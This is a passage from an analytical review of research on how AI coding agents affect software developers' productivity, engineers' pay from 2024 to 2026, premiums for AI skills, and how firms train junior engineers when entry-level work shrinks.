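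The refusals show that developers value agents highly, but not how much faster agents make them, since the first trial's participants also thought AI was helping. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted a substantial time saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat accurate, and the tasks they held back probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted.

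Surveys produce much higher estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The reason may be that people use AI for things that were never worth doing by hand. For example, a researcher might spend ten minutes building an interactive chart that would once have taken a day, even though the project doesn't need one. METR's staff, who knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

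METR's latest design lets every participant use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study is a pilot with a single task, and it has no comparison group working without AI. If Opus 4.6 was already better than working by hand, the total gain from Fable 5 over working by hand is larger than 1.8 times.

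The early-2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about agents in late 2026. Experienced developers very probably work faster with current agents on many tasks, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much faster.

### Who gets more out of an agent?

Cursor released an agent in November 2024. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Once the agent became the default way to generate code, the organizations with access merged 39% more code changes into their main programs each week. They did not reverse significantly more changes over the next six months.

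This result is compatible with the slowdown METR found at about the same time. METR timed fixed tasks in projects the developers knew well, while Sarkar counted changes by many kinds of developers, who could choose new tasks that suited the agent. Some changes may also have been smaller than before. Sarkar also had only eight organizations for comparison, so a few unusual ones could shift the result.

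More experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. Those with 6.6 more years of work experience had an acceptance rate about 6% higher, after adjusting for role, industry and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted more suggestions. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote anything, and people who planned first accepted more of its code. LeadDev quotes Sarkar's suggestion that agents may move production away from "the syntactic activity of typing code" and toward giving instructions.

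Acceptance is a weak measure of skill, though. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they are unlikely to be better judges of code. They may have asked for easier things or checked less carefully. The experience effect is also small. If a developer accepts 50 of every 100 proposed changes, one with 6.6 more years of experience accepts about 53.

Anthropic tried to measure success more directly. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

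Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Novice sessions reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with about 91% for the others. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in a software-related occupation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

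Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and going from intermediate to expert added at most about five percentage points to the rate of verified success. However, a typical expert prompt set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Longer output isn't necessarily more useful, but if experts attempt more in each session, success rates alone may understate their advantage.

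Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Anthropic concludes that a coding background is less relevant when people use agents, and that people get better results if they have domain expertise, which means understanding the problem a program is meant to solve.

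Anthropic's method rates a person's expertise at the specific task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules a script must apply when reconciling accounts, then notice that the script mishandles a month-end case. Even a senior engineer counts as a beginner when asking a first question about Rust, a programming language.

One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is somebody with deep knowledge of a program's existing code, so the expertise rating includes technical knowledge when the task itself is technical. This complicates Anthropic's conclusion, because the higher success rate of experts can't show that understanding a business matters and understanding software doesn't.

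Comparing occupations is a better test of the value of a coding background, but the groups probably attempt different things. A lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts may be much easier to write than an engineer's change to a payment system. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are also unlikely to be typical lawyers. The five-point gap shows that many people without programming jobs can get working code for their own purposes, but not that they could do an engineer's job.

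The ratings are also partly circular because the model rated expertise and success from the same conversation. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so if a session went badly for some unrelated reason, the user may have looked less expert. Experts may also ask for more tests, which leaves more evidence of success even when the result is no better. Anthropic can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. It also sells Claude Code, so it benefits from the finding that people in every occupation can use it successfully.

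The novice gap is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it. The smaller differences between intermediate users and experts, or between engineers and people in other occupations, are much less certain.

### What novices' code costs other people

An agent lets a beginner produce a large code change without being able to judge it, so someone else has to review it. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people had made with agents on GitHub. "Vibe coding" here means directing an agent in ordinary language and checking what it writes. The study split the developers into a more experienced half and a less experienced half, based on how many commits they had made per year since opening their accounts.

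The less experienced half changed 47% more files per pull request. Their acceptance rate was 31% lower, they received 4.5 times as many review comments, and their pull requests took five times as long to resolve. In some of the pull requests with the most comments, the agent's code didn't suit the project's testing system or privacy rules, which an experienced contributor would probably have known about before starting.

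Commits per year measure activity on GitHub more than skill, so an excellent engineer who works on private code at a bank would look inexperienced. Maintainers may also approve changes with little scrutiny when they know the contributor. Reviewers already accepted more work from experienced contributors before agents existed, so the study shows that experience still matters, but not that agents made it matter more.

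*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found another difference in how people check agents' work. Core developers, who contributed the most to their projects, more consistently required automated checks to pass before they accepted an agent's pull request. Other developers were more likely to merge one without running any checks. Both groups accepted most agent-written changes unmodified, about 74% on average.

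An employer gains from a novice's work with an agent only if that work is worth more than the time other people spend checking and correcting it. If a senior engineer spends three hours reviewing and fixing a novice's change but could have produced the same change with an agent in two, the firm would have saved an hour of the senior engineer's time by leaving the novice out. The firm may still want the novice to do the work as training.

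### More code, but little more finished software

Demirer and colleagues compared successive tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently raised commits by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

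Agents that work alongside the developer account for much of the 30% rise in releases. According to Demirer and colleagues, these agents increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Autocomplete increased releases by another 10%, so the two together account for roughly the whole rise.

Demirer and colleagues based their low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, on this pattern of shrinking gains. The effects on coding were larger for less active developers, which doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that experience helps. Less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled, and somebody who made two commits a month can triple that more easily than somebody who made sixty. Commits also measure how much code people write rather than how much reviewers accept, so less active developers can gain most in quantity while experienced ones keep an advantage in producing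 code that others want.

The gap between code and finished software is even larger in company data. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026, and the difference-in-differences design compares firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all.

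| Change after a firm adopts | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

The increases in code from agents were all statistically significant, while for assistants only the increase in commits was. The gains are smaller than those on GitHub partly because some engineers at firms that adopt an agent rarely use it.

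Chen and Stratton found that code review became a bottleneck after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. As far as the data can show, firms completed no more tasks than before. The tasks didn't seem to get bigger either, so larger tasks probably don't explain why the number completed didn't rise.

A finding of "no significant change" is compatible with a useful gain. The estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, but not one of 10%, which would be very valuable to a firm with 1,000 engineers. Firms also chose when to adopt, which was a problem in studies of Copilot. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long legal and security approval took. That is plausible, but these dates are less clearly accidental than those of the GitHub contract reviews that Raymond and Dillon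 used.

They also found no detectable change in employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but for engineers they can only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%. Raymond and Dillon estimate that lower hiring shrank technical staff by about 2% over a year, which would be far too small to detect here. So these results don't contradict the evidence that coding tools reduced junior hiring.

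Faster coding can also create more repair work. The review article *Vibe Coding* describes data from Faros AI, another engineering analytics company, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had each grown several times faster than their output. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the firms could have contributed, but the trends fit Chen and Stratton's finding that more of the code needed correcting.

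### Which skills gained?

Fluency in writing code has lost some value because an agent can supply most of it. The skills that have become more valuable are specifying a task precisely, dividing it into parts an agent can handle, noticing when the agent has misunderstood, and judging whether a change is safe to accept. Knowledge of the particular system helps with all of these. For example, an engineer who remembers that a shop ships from two countries will tell the agent before it starts.

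Deep technical knowledge and domain expertise both matter, and their relative importance depends on the task. An accountant's knowledge may be enough for a script that reconciles accounts, but changing a system that handles payments for millions of people requires someone who understands how the software could fail. Many engineers gained that understanding by writing code themselves, and newcomers who rely on agents may get less of that practice.

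The evidence that competence helps people use coding agents is stronger than the evidence that mastery helps further. Intermediate users did almost as well as experts in Anthropic's data, and 6.6 years of experience made only a small difference at Cursor's customers. However, both studies average over a very large number of tasks, most of them ordinary. If mastery matters mainly for one task in a hundred, such as finding a fault that appears only under heavy traffic, the average would hardly show its benefit, even if that task was worth more than the other 99.

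It is not yet clear whether agents have changed who succeeds in open-source software. Success there should depend more on a programmer's lasting advantages, such as skill and reputation, if AI multiplied the output of the best programmers, and less if it let everyone do good work. Ibrahim and Zaki found no clear change after ChatGPT's release, but their study provides little evidence about agents in particular. Their data end in September 2025, and they judged each piece of work at least two years after it began, so they could not yet judge a package built with an agent in the summer of 2025. The study also covers only people who publish packages for other programmers, and their success depends on being known as well as on skill.

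### Did the productivity ceiling rise?

Averages across thousands of developers are a poor measure of the productivity ceiling, which concerns only the most skilled engineers. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 people likely to be near that ceiling, all core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each of their changes without AI.

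In the last quarter of 2025, about 1% of the contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken at least 24 hours by hand. The share rose to 5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% in the second. Even the best engineer can't do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day. The share of days that produced changes that would have taken at least 12 hours by hand rose from 7% to 25% over the same period.

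Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The three models' estimates also varied considerably, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the median pull request. But the trend is less sensitive to such errors, since a model that consistently overestimates would have done so for 2025 as well.

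METR (2026) used a similar method on seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that they finished work 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code as without it. It considers these figures a soft upper bound too. Staff who ran several agents at once may have saved more time.

Running several agents at once could greatly raise the ceiling on an engineer's output, but the engineer's attention limits the gain. Suppose each task takes an agent 40 minutes, plus 10 minutes of the engineer's attention to specify it and check the result. With one agent, the engineer finishes a task every 50 minutes. With five, the engineer finishes one every 10 minutes and is always busy, so a sixth agent would add nothing. If each task needs 30 minutes of checking, the engineer can't finish more than two an hour with any number of agents.

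Under these conditions, an engineer who specifies and checks a task in five minutes can produce twice as much as a colleague who takes ten, provided the faster engineer doesn't miss more errors. When people wrote the code themselves, saving those five minutes would have made little difference to a day's output. This is a good reason to expect agents to widen the gap between engineers, at least until agents can do the checking reliably, but none of these studies has measured how checking speed varies among engineers who run many agents.

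Progress at AI companies suggests that some of the extra output is useful. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company that builds agents also probably uses them better than most of its customers do.

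Agents still can't do all of this work alone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks were not specifically software engineering, but the results show why a capable person directing agents can still produce better work than the agents alone.

The ceiling on how much code one person can produce has almost certainly risen, and much of the rise seems to have come in 2026. The ceiling on useful, finished software has probably risen too, but by less and by an unknown amount. Chen and Stratton's results don't rule this out, because if 20 engineers at a firm of 1,000 tripled their finished output and nobody else's changed, the firm's total would rise by only 4%, well within the range the study's data allow.

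## What skilled engineers were paid from 2024 to 2026

The median American software developer earned $133,080 in May 2024, according to BLS. That was 10% more than in May 2021, but prices had risen about 17% in the meantime.

| Developers' wages | Earlier figure | The same in May 2024 dollars | May 2024 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, since May 2021 | $120,700 | $140,900 | $133,080 | −5.5% |
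| Average, since May 2021 | $121,000 | $141,200 | $144,570 | +2.4% |
| 90th percentile, since May 2022 | $198,100 | $212,900 | $211,450 | −0.7% |

Average pay grew faster than median pay, so pay probably grew fastest among the better paid. But even at the 90th percentile, developers' pay only roughly kept up with prices after 2022.

These figures leave out stock, which still sets pay at the large technology companies apart. In 2025, typical Google packages reported on Levels.fyi were roughly $200,000 for an entry-level engineer, $400,000 for a senior engineer and more than $500,000 for a staff engineer. The entry-level and senior packages were each about twice the median for the same level at ordinary American employers.

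### Rising advertised pay and missing junior jobs

In September 2026 Jack Kennedy of Indeed Hiring Lab reported that advertised pay had risen about 46% since 2021 in the third of American occupations most exposed to AI, and 25% in the least exposed third. The most exposed third includes software development, data analysis, marketing and banking, while the least exposed includes nursing, cleaning and manufacturing. Advertised pay in moderately exposed jobs rose 41%, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026). Prices rose by roughly a quarter over these years, so advertised pay in the least exposed jobs rose little or not at all in real terms.

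Job ads also shifted from entry-level toward senior roles. Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), a detailed account of Kennedy's study by a company that sells interview coaching, reports this shift among ads that stated a salary. In the most exposed occupations, the entry-level share of these ads fell from 29% to 10% between 2021 and 2026, and the senior share rose from 22% to 47%. The least exposed occupations shifted in the same direction, by about a third as much.

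A shift like this raises average advertised pay even if no employer offers anyone a raise. The table applies Kennedy's shares to 100 ads in each year, using invented salaries that stay the same from year to year.

| Level | Advertised salary | Ads in 2021 | Ads in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $80,000 | 29 | 10 |
| Middle | $120,000 | 49 | 43 |
| Senior | $160,000 | 22 | 47 |
| Average of all 100 ads | | $117,200 | $134,800 |

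The average rises 15%, but a graduate who finds a job still gets $80,000. If all 29 entry-level ads had disappeared and the other 71 had stayed the same, the average would have risen 13%.

Kennedy used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how much faster pay grew in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. The estimate is an extra 5.7% after adjusting for the mix of occupations, 4.7% when comparing each job title only with itself, and 2.4% when holding the mix of seniority within each occupation constant. The 2.4% estimate could be due to chance.

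That comparison may lower the estimate so little because job titles are an imperfect guide to seniority. An ad for a "software engineer" can be aimed at a graduate or someone with ten years of experience. If the graduate ads disappear, average advertised pay for that title goes up.

Indeed warns that holding seniority constant may "over-correct". If AI caused employers to advertise more senior jobs, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. That is a fair objection when measuring how AI changed the jobs on offer, but the 2.4% is the better figure for an engineer who wants to know whether AI raised pay for the same kind of job.

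*AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026) goes further, describing most of the 5.7% as a premium for experience in directing AI systems. Kennedy's data can't show that, because they don't cover how senior engineers use AI. The fall from 5.7% to 2.4% shows only that much of the increase came from the changing mix of seniority.

Duprey also reports that advertised senior pay rose 45% in exposed occupations and 28% in less exposed ones, but Indeed treats the differences between seniority levels as only suggestive. When it measured pay growth from 2022 instead of 2021, the gap between more and less exposed jobs was much the same at every level. Much of the extra gain for senior workers therefore seems to date from the hiring boom before ChatGPT existed.

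Advertised pay has also been growing slowly. Between early 2025 and early 2026, it rose 2.9% for salaried jobs of all kinds and 1.7% for hourly jobs, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. But hourly pay in software development ads fell, HR Dive noted. Those ads presumably include many contract jobs, so they are weak evidence of what permanent senior jobs pay.

### Occupations that reward experience

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, looked at whether AI's effect on pay depends on how much an occupation rewards experience. Davis measures this reward by the "experience premium", the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation earn more than new ones. The premium is below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers, with a median of 40% across 205 American occupations.

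AI exposure alone had no visible relationship with wage growth after 2022, but one appeared when Davis allowed the relationship to vary with the experience premium. The table shows how much annual wage growth changes when an occupation's AI exposure is one standard deviation higher, which is a large difference in exposure.

| Occupation's experience premium | Change in annual wage growth |
|---|---|
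| None | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points |
| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.2 points |

The fall at the top of the table is statistically clear, but Davis calls the gain at the bottom only likely. A straight line through the first two results implies that exposure stops hurting wage growth when the experience premium reaches about 49%. In the Levels.fyi data, senior engineers at ordinary American employers earned 71% more than entry-level ones. If the two measures are comparable, software engineering is above that threshold.

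The effects are small, though. On a salary of $150,000, an extra 0.2 percentage points is worth $300 after a year.

Davis concludes that the rewards for experience are growing in exposed occupations. He argues that this is because AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, but complements the tacit knowledge they gain on the job. This is plausible for programmers, but his regression doesn't test it directly, because it uses wage growth for each whole occupation, not separate figures for new and experienced workers. If employers stopped hiring juniors in well-paid exposed occupations, average wages there would rise even if nobody got a raise. They would rise most where juniors earn much less than seniors, which is the pattern Davis found.

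His figures for computer systems design, an industry that employs many programmers, are harder to explain that way. Employment there has fallen 5% since late 2022, while average weekly pay has risen 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. If everyone who left had earned half the average, their departure would have raised average pay by only 2.6%. Firms may also have replaced departing juniors with seniors, but that shift would have to be large to explain the whole difference.

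### Falling pay relative to colleagues

Another study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), finds that AI exposure lowers pay. It covers American industries that rely on office and knowledge work, such as information, finance and professional services, using the BLS wage survey up to 2025 and Revelio Labs data up to June 2026. The Revelio analysis compares occupations within the same firm and year, and accounts for exposed jobs often being easier to do from home.

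The results compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with one at the 10th. From 2022 to 2026, after inflation, advertised pay in the more exposed occupation fell 8.7% relative to the less exposed one, and starting pay fell 10.8%. In the BLS survey, which covers everyone in a job and not just new hires, the relative fall in pay was 4.9% by 2025, with no detectable change in employment.

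Starting pay fell by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, but did not change by a statistically significant amount in senior positions. Junior pay fell for workers of every age, including those over 40, so the fall was not confined to recent graduates.

The starting-pay figures are partly modeled, because Revelio estimates each job's pay from advertisements, visa applications, Levels.fyi and similar sources. But advertised pay, which doesn't depend on these estimates, fell nearly as much.

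Indeed's results seem to point the other way, mostly because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose a bank raises its programmers' pay by 4% and its branch managers' pay by 8%, while restaurants raise cooks' pay by 3%. The programmers have gained relative to the cooks but fallen behind the branch managers. Indeed's method is closer to comparing the programmers with the cooks, while Azar and colleagues compare them with others at the same bank.

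Comparing workers within the same firm isolates the effect of AI better, because it removes anything that affected the whole firm, such as higher interest rates or a good year for banks. But it can't show whether programmers' pay rose or fell in absolute terms. A correction of pandemic over-hiring could also be mistaken for an effect of AI, if firms had hired too many programmers and too few branch managers. To address this, Azar and colleagues also compare workers within the same detailed occupation, whose exposure to AI differed because firms and cities employed slightly different specialists. They report that the fall in pay remains in this comparison.

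### Fewer rival offers

Workers in exposed occupations have also become less likely to change jobs. In the same comparison, the share who moved straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, or more than a quarter of its earlier level. The share who left work for a longer period did not change significantly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) also found that job switching fell more among workers with high AI exposure. They found that AI's positive association with wage growth weakened markedly after large language models arrived.

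Much of the boom in engineers' pay in the 2010s came from employers bidding for each other's engineers. Azar and colleagues found that, on average, a 1% higher wage reduced a worker's chance of leaving by about 2.3%. After ChatGPT's release, this effect weakened among workers highly exposed to AI and changed little among others. Employers have less reason to pay well when their staff are less likely to leave over pay.

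A standard formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. If a worker brings in P dollars, and a 1% higher wage cuts the chance of leaving by E%, the employer's most profitable wage is

w = P ÷ (1 + 1/(2E))

An engineer who brings in $200,000 would earn about $164,000 when E is 2.27, the study's average. If E dropped to 1.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the engineer would earn $150,000, about $14,000 less for work worth just as much. The formula ignores bargaining, bonuses and other factors, and Azar and colleagues offer it only as a benchmark. But it shows how AI could lower an expert's pay without doing any of the expert's work, by making other employers less eager to hire.

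### Base pay in American payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll records show the fall in young workers' employment, found that firms adjusted the number of people they employed rather than base pay. Azar and colleagues, however, found lower pay with no detectable change in employment.

The studies conflict partly because they measure different people's pay. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so a weak market first lowers the pay they offer new hires. Payroll records cover both groups. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because the BLS survey also covers existing staff and still shows a relative fall. The payroll study also compares occupations across the whole economy, and base pay excludes the bonuses and stock that firms can change most easily.

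Both results fit weaker demand for exposed workers better than a large increase in the number of people able to do their jobs. If AI had let many more people into programming, as scanners did for inventory clerks, employment should have risen while pay fell, and neither study found that. Both results are also consistent with senior engineers doing no worse than before, but neither shows a sharp general rise in senior pay.

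### A shrinking skill premium in Beijing

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI hurts the most educated workers, the opposite of the Dallas result. The study used almost 5 million job ads from 2018 to 2024. It averaged advertised pay in each neighborhood and rated how exposed the neighborhood's jobs had been to AI in 2018.

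After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay in a neighborhood was 13% to 14% lower, relative to other neighborhoods, for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. Employers kept advertising for highly educated workers in exposed neighborhoods, but the pay in those ads fell. In a separate analysis, AI exposure was associated with higher pay in jobs that required little education and lower pay in jobs that required a master's degree or more. The researchers argue that AI lets less skilled people do work such as coding and data analysis, which makes advanced skills less scarce.

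The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to AI. Pay in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, the year China's government tightened its regulation of technology companies. The estimated fall was largest in 2023, at 17.5%, but OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and Baidu opened its rival chatbot to the general public only at the end of August that year. By 2024 the estimated effect had shrunk to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. He and colleagues adjusted for each neighborhood's share of technology jobs, but that share is only a rough measure of how much the tighter regulation affected each neighborhood.

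The evidence on education is even weaker. When He and colleagues tested whether AI's effect after ChatGPT's release depended on education, the result could easily have been due to chance. Their original estimates are also implausibly large. Taken literally, they imply that one standard deviation more education multiplies pay more than fivefold.

The study also covers all jobs in a neighborhood, not just programming jobs, and education is a poor measure of programming skill. A new graduate with a master's degree has a lot of education but little experience. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, as Davis suggests, the premium for education could shrink while the premium for experience grows. The Beijing result is therefore a reason to doubt that AI always favors skilled workers, but it is weak evidence about senior engineers.

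### Extra pay for AI skills

Employers that want AI skills advertise much higher salaries. *AI Skills Salary Premium*, from the career-services site NextChapter, compared about 13,000 American job ads that asked for a specific AI skill with about 19,000 that never mentioned AI. As of December 2026, the median advertised salary was 47% higher in the ads that asked for an AI skill, at $195,000 compared with $133,000.

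Differences in the kind of job accounted for more than half of that gap. When NextChapter compared ads for the same function, level and industry, the gap shrank to 20%, or about $32,000 a year. Some of the remaining gap may exist because employers that ask for AI skills pay all their staff more. A bank that pays everyone 20% more than its rivals and asks for AI skills would produce the same gap even if it paid nothing extra for those skills.

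Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) reports a smaller premium, based on data from the staffing company Randstad and the labor-market firm Lightcast. Employers pay much of this premium through bonuses because their salary ranges have not caught up. The BLS survey leaves out most bonuses, so it would miss much of it.

Having "AI" in a job title is not enough to raise pay. Glassdoor compared salaries advertised in the first seven months of 2025 for jobs in the same occupation with and without "AI" in the title.

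| Occupation | No AI in the title | AI in the title | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise architect | $135,000 | $144,000 | +7% |
| Data engineer | $119,000 | $121,000 | +1% |
| Machine learning engineer | $132,000 | $124,000 | −6% |
| Full stack engineer | $117,000 | $104,000 | −12% |

Machine learning engineers build AI systems whether or not their title includes "AI", so the label adds little information. Full stack engineers build both the part of a website that users see and the part that runs on the company's servers. Some ads for AI full stack engineers may come from young startups that pay partly in stock. Architects, who plan how a large company's systems fit together, do the least coding of these four groups and have the largest premium.

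In an Indeed survey described in People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth*, most employers said they paid more to hire people with AI skills, but more than half of employees in AI-exposed roles said their earnings had stayed flat or fallen over the past year. Engineers may therefore have to change employers to get the higher pay, but people in AI-exposed occupations are changing jobs less.

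"AI skills" in these sources can mean anything from using a chatbot well to designing a new model. Being able to use a coding agent will probably add little to an engineer's pay once most engineers can do it. The skill of training a model across thousands of chips will likely stay scarce for longer, because few people get the chance to practice it.

### Packages worth $100 million or more

A very small number of AI researchers earn far more than ordinary salary ranges. In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting for a new AI laboratory. Bloomberg reported that Meta had offered more than $200 million over several years to Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down roughly half as much. These packages are largely stock, so what the researchers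 receive depends on the share price and on how long they stay.

Rosen's superstar model explains why one person could be worth this much. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on AI computing, and a researcher finds a way to get the same results for 1% less. That idea saves $200 million a year. Spending on AI computing has grown greatly since the 2010s, and the value of a slightly better idea has grown with it.

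The value of a researcher's work sets only the most a company would pay. The offers came close to that limit because several very rich companies wanted the same few people. Facebook and Google had bid against each other for engineers in much the same way a decade earlier, but for far more people and with far less money. Researchers who have worked on the largest models also know from experience which approaches failed, and a rival would have to spend a great deal on computing to find that out.

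### Which premium rewards deep programming skill?

The pay premium for seniority comes closest to measuring what employers pay for programming skill. Senior and staff engineers have to find faults that others can't and judge whether a change is safe, which takes a thorough understanding of software. But firms also promote people for planning, negotiating and leading others, so an excellent programmer who avoids those tasks may not get much of the premium.

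This premium has probably widened in AI-exposed jobs, though not necessarily because senior engineers earn more. At ordinary employers, the median package is $105,000 at entry level and $180,000 for senior engineers, a skill premium of 71%. If junior pay fell by 7.5%, as in the comparison by Azar and colleagues, and senior pay stayed the same, the premium would rise to 85%.

Only some of the jobs that pay a premium for AI skills require deep programming skill. An engineer needs that skill to rewrite a model's code so that it runs 5% faster on the same chips, and a company with a large computing bill has good reason to pay for it. Many other jobs in the same statistics involve connecting an existing model to a company's data, which a competent engineer can learn to do fairly quickly.

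Companies offer the largest pay packages mainly for research judgment and rare experience. The people who receive them usually program well, but so do hundreds of thousands of engineers who will never get such an offer. These packages are what most people have heard about pay in AI, but they are poor evidence of the value of programming skill.

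## How new experts are trained when entry-level work shrinks

Most senior engineers learned their trade by doing simple work that an employer needed done anyway. A new graduate fixes a web form, a senior engineer explains why the fix would break another page, and the graduate tries again. Employers now hire fewer juniors, so fewer people get this practice. Some economists expect a shortage of senior engineers to follow.

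### How simple work paid for training

Suppose a firm pays a graduate $100,000 a year, and its senior engineers spend $30,000 worth of their time teaching the graduate. If the graduate's simple fixes are worth $120,000, the training costs the firm a net $10,000 a year. If an agent can make the same fixes for $5,000, the graduate's work saves the firm only $5,000, and the net cost of training rises to $125,000.

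A firm that pays to train a graduate may not recover the money. Once the graduate is skilled, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer a higher salary, and the firm has to match it or lose the engineer. The economist Gary Becker used this problem to explain why firms are reluctant to pay for general skills, which are useful to other employers too. Firms take less risk when they teach knowledge of their own systems, because rivals have little use for it.

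Firms that train juniors risk losing them to rivals. Luis Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that firms dealt with this risk by giving juniors work that earned money while they learned. A law firm, for example, could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI takes over that work, the firm loses the income that paid for training, and rivals can still hire away the people it trains.

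### Garicano and Rayo's model of apprenticeship

Garicano and Rayo model this argument mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). Trainees have no money to pay for lessons, so they accept less pay than their work is worth in exchange for training. They can leave at any time with whatever they have learned, so the master teaches them gradually, holding back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile.

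AI does the simplest work almost for free, so trainees are useful only once they can outperform it. AI may also make fully trained people more productive. According to Garicano and Rayo, training is at least as profitable for the expert who provides it as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Below that ratio, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

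A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid for T years and then produces, and earns, Y dollars a year. Both sides value future money less by a rate r per year. A trainee with t years left would leave if their current output were worth more than Y × e^(−rt), so the master has to start them at Y × e^(−rT) and let their output grow at the rate r. That growth exactly offsets the discounting, so the trainee's work over T years is worth, at the start,

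T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the master more years of free work, but from a trainee who knows less. The best length for the master is 1/r years, and the trainee then starts by producing Y/e, or about 37% of Y. AI interferes with this arrangement only if it can already produce that much. The table sets r at 20% a year, so training lasts five years.

| | Trained person's yearly output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the master |
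|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200,000 | None | | 5.0 | $368,000 |
| AI does simple work | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 | $347,000 |
| AI does harder work | $200,000 | $150,000 | 1.33 | 1.4 | $216,000 |
| AI also helps experts | $450,000 | $150,000 | 3 | 5.0 | $828,000 |

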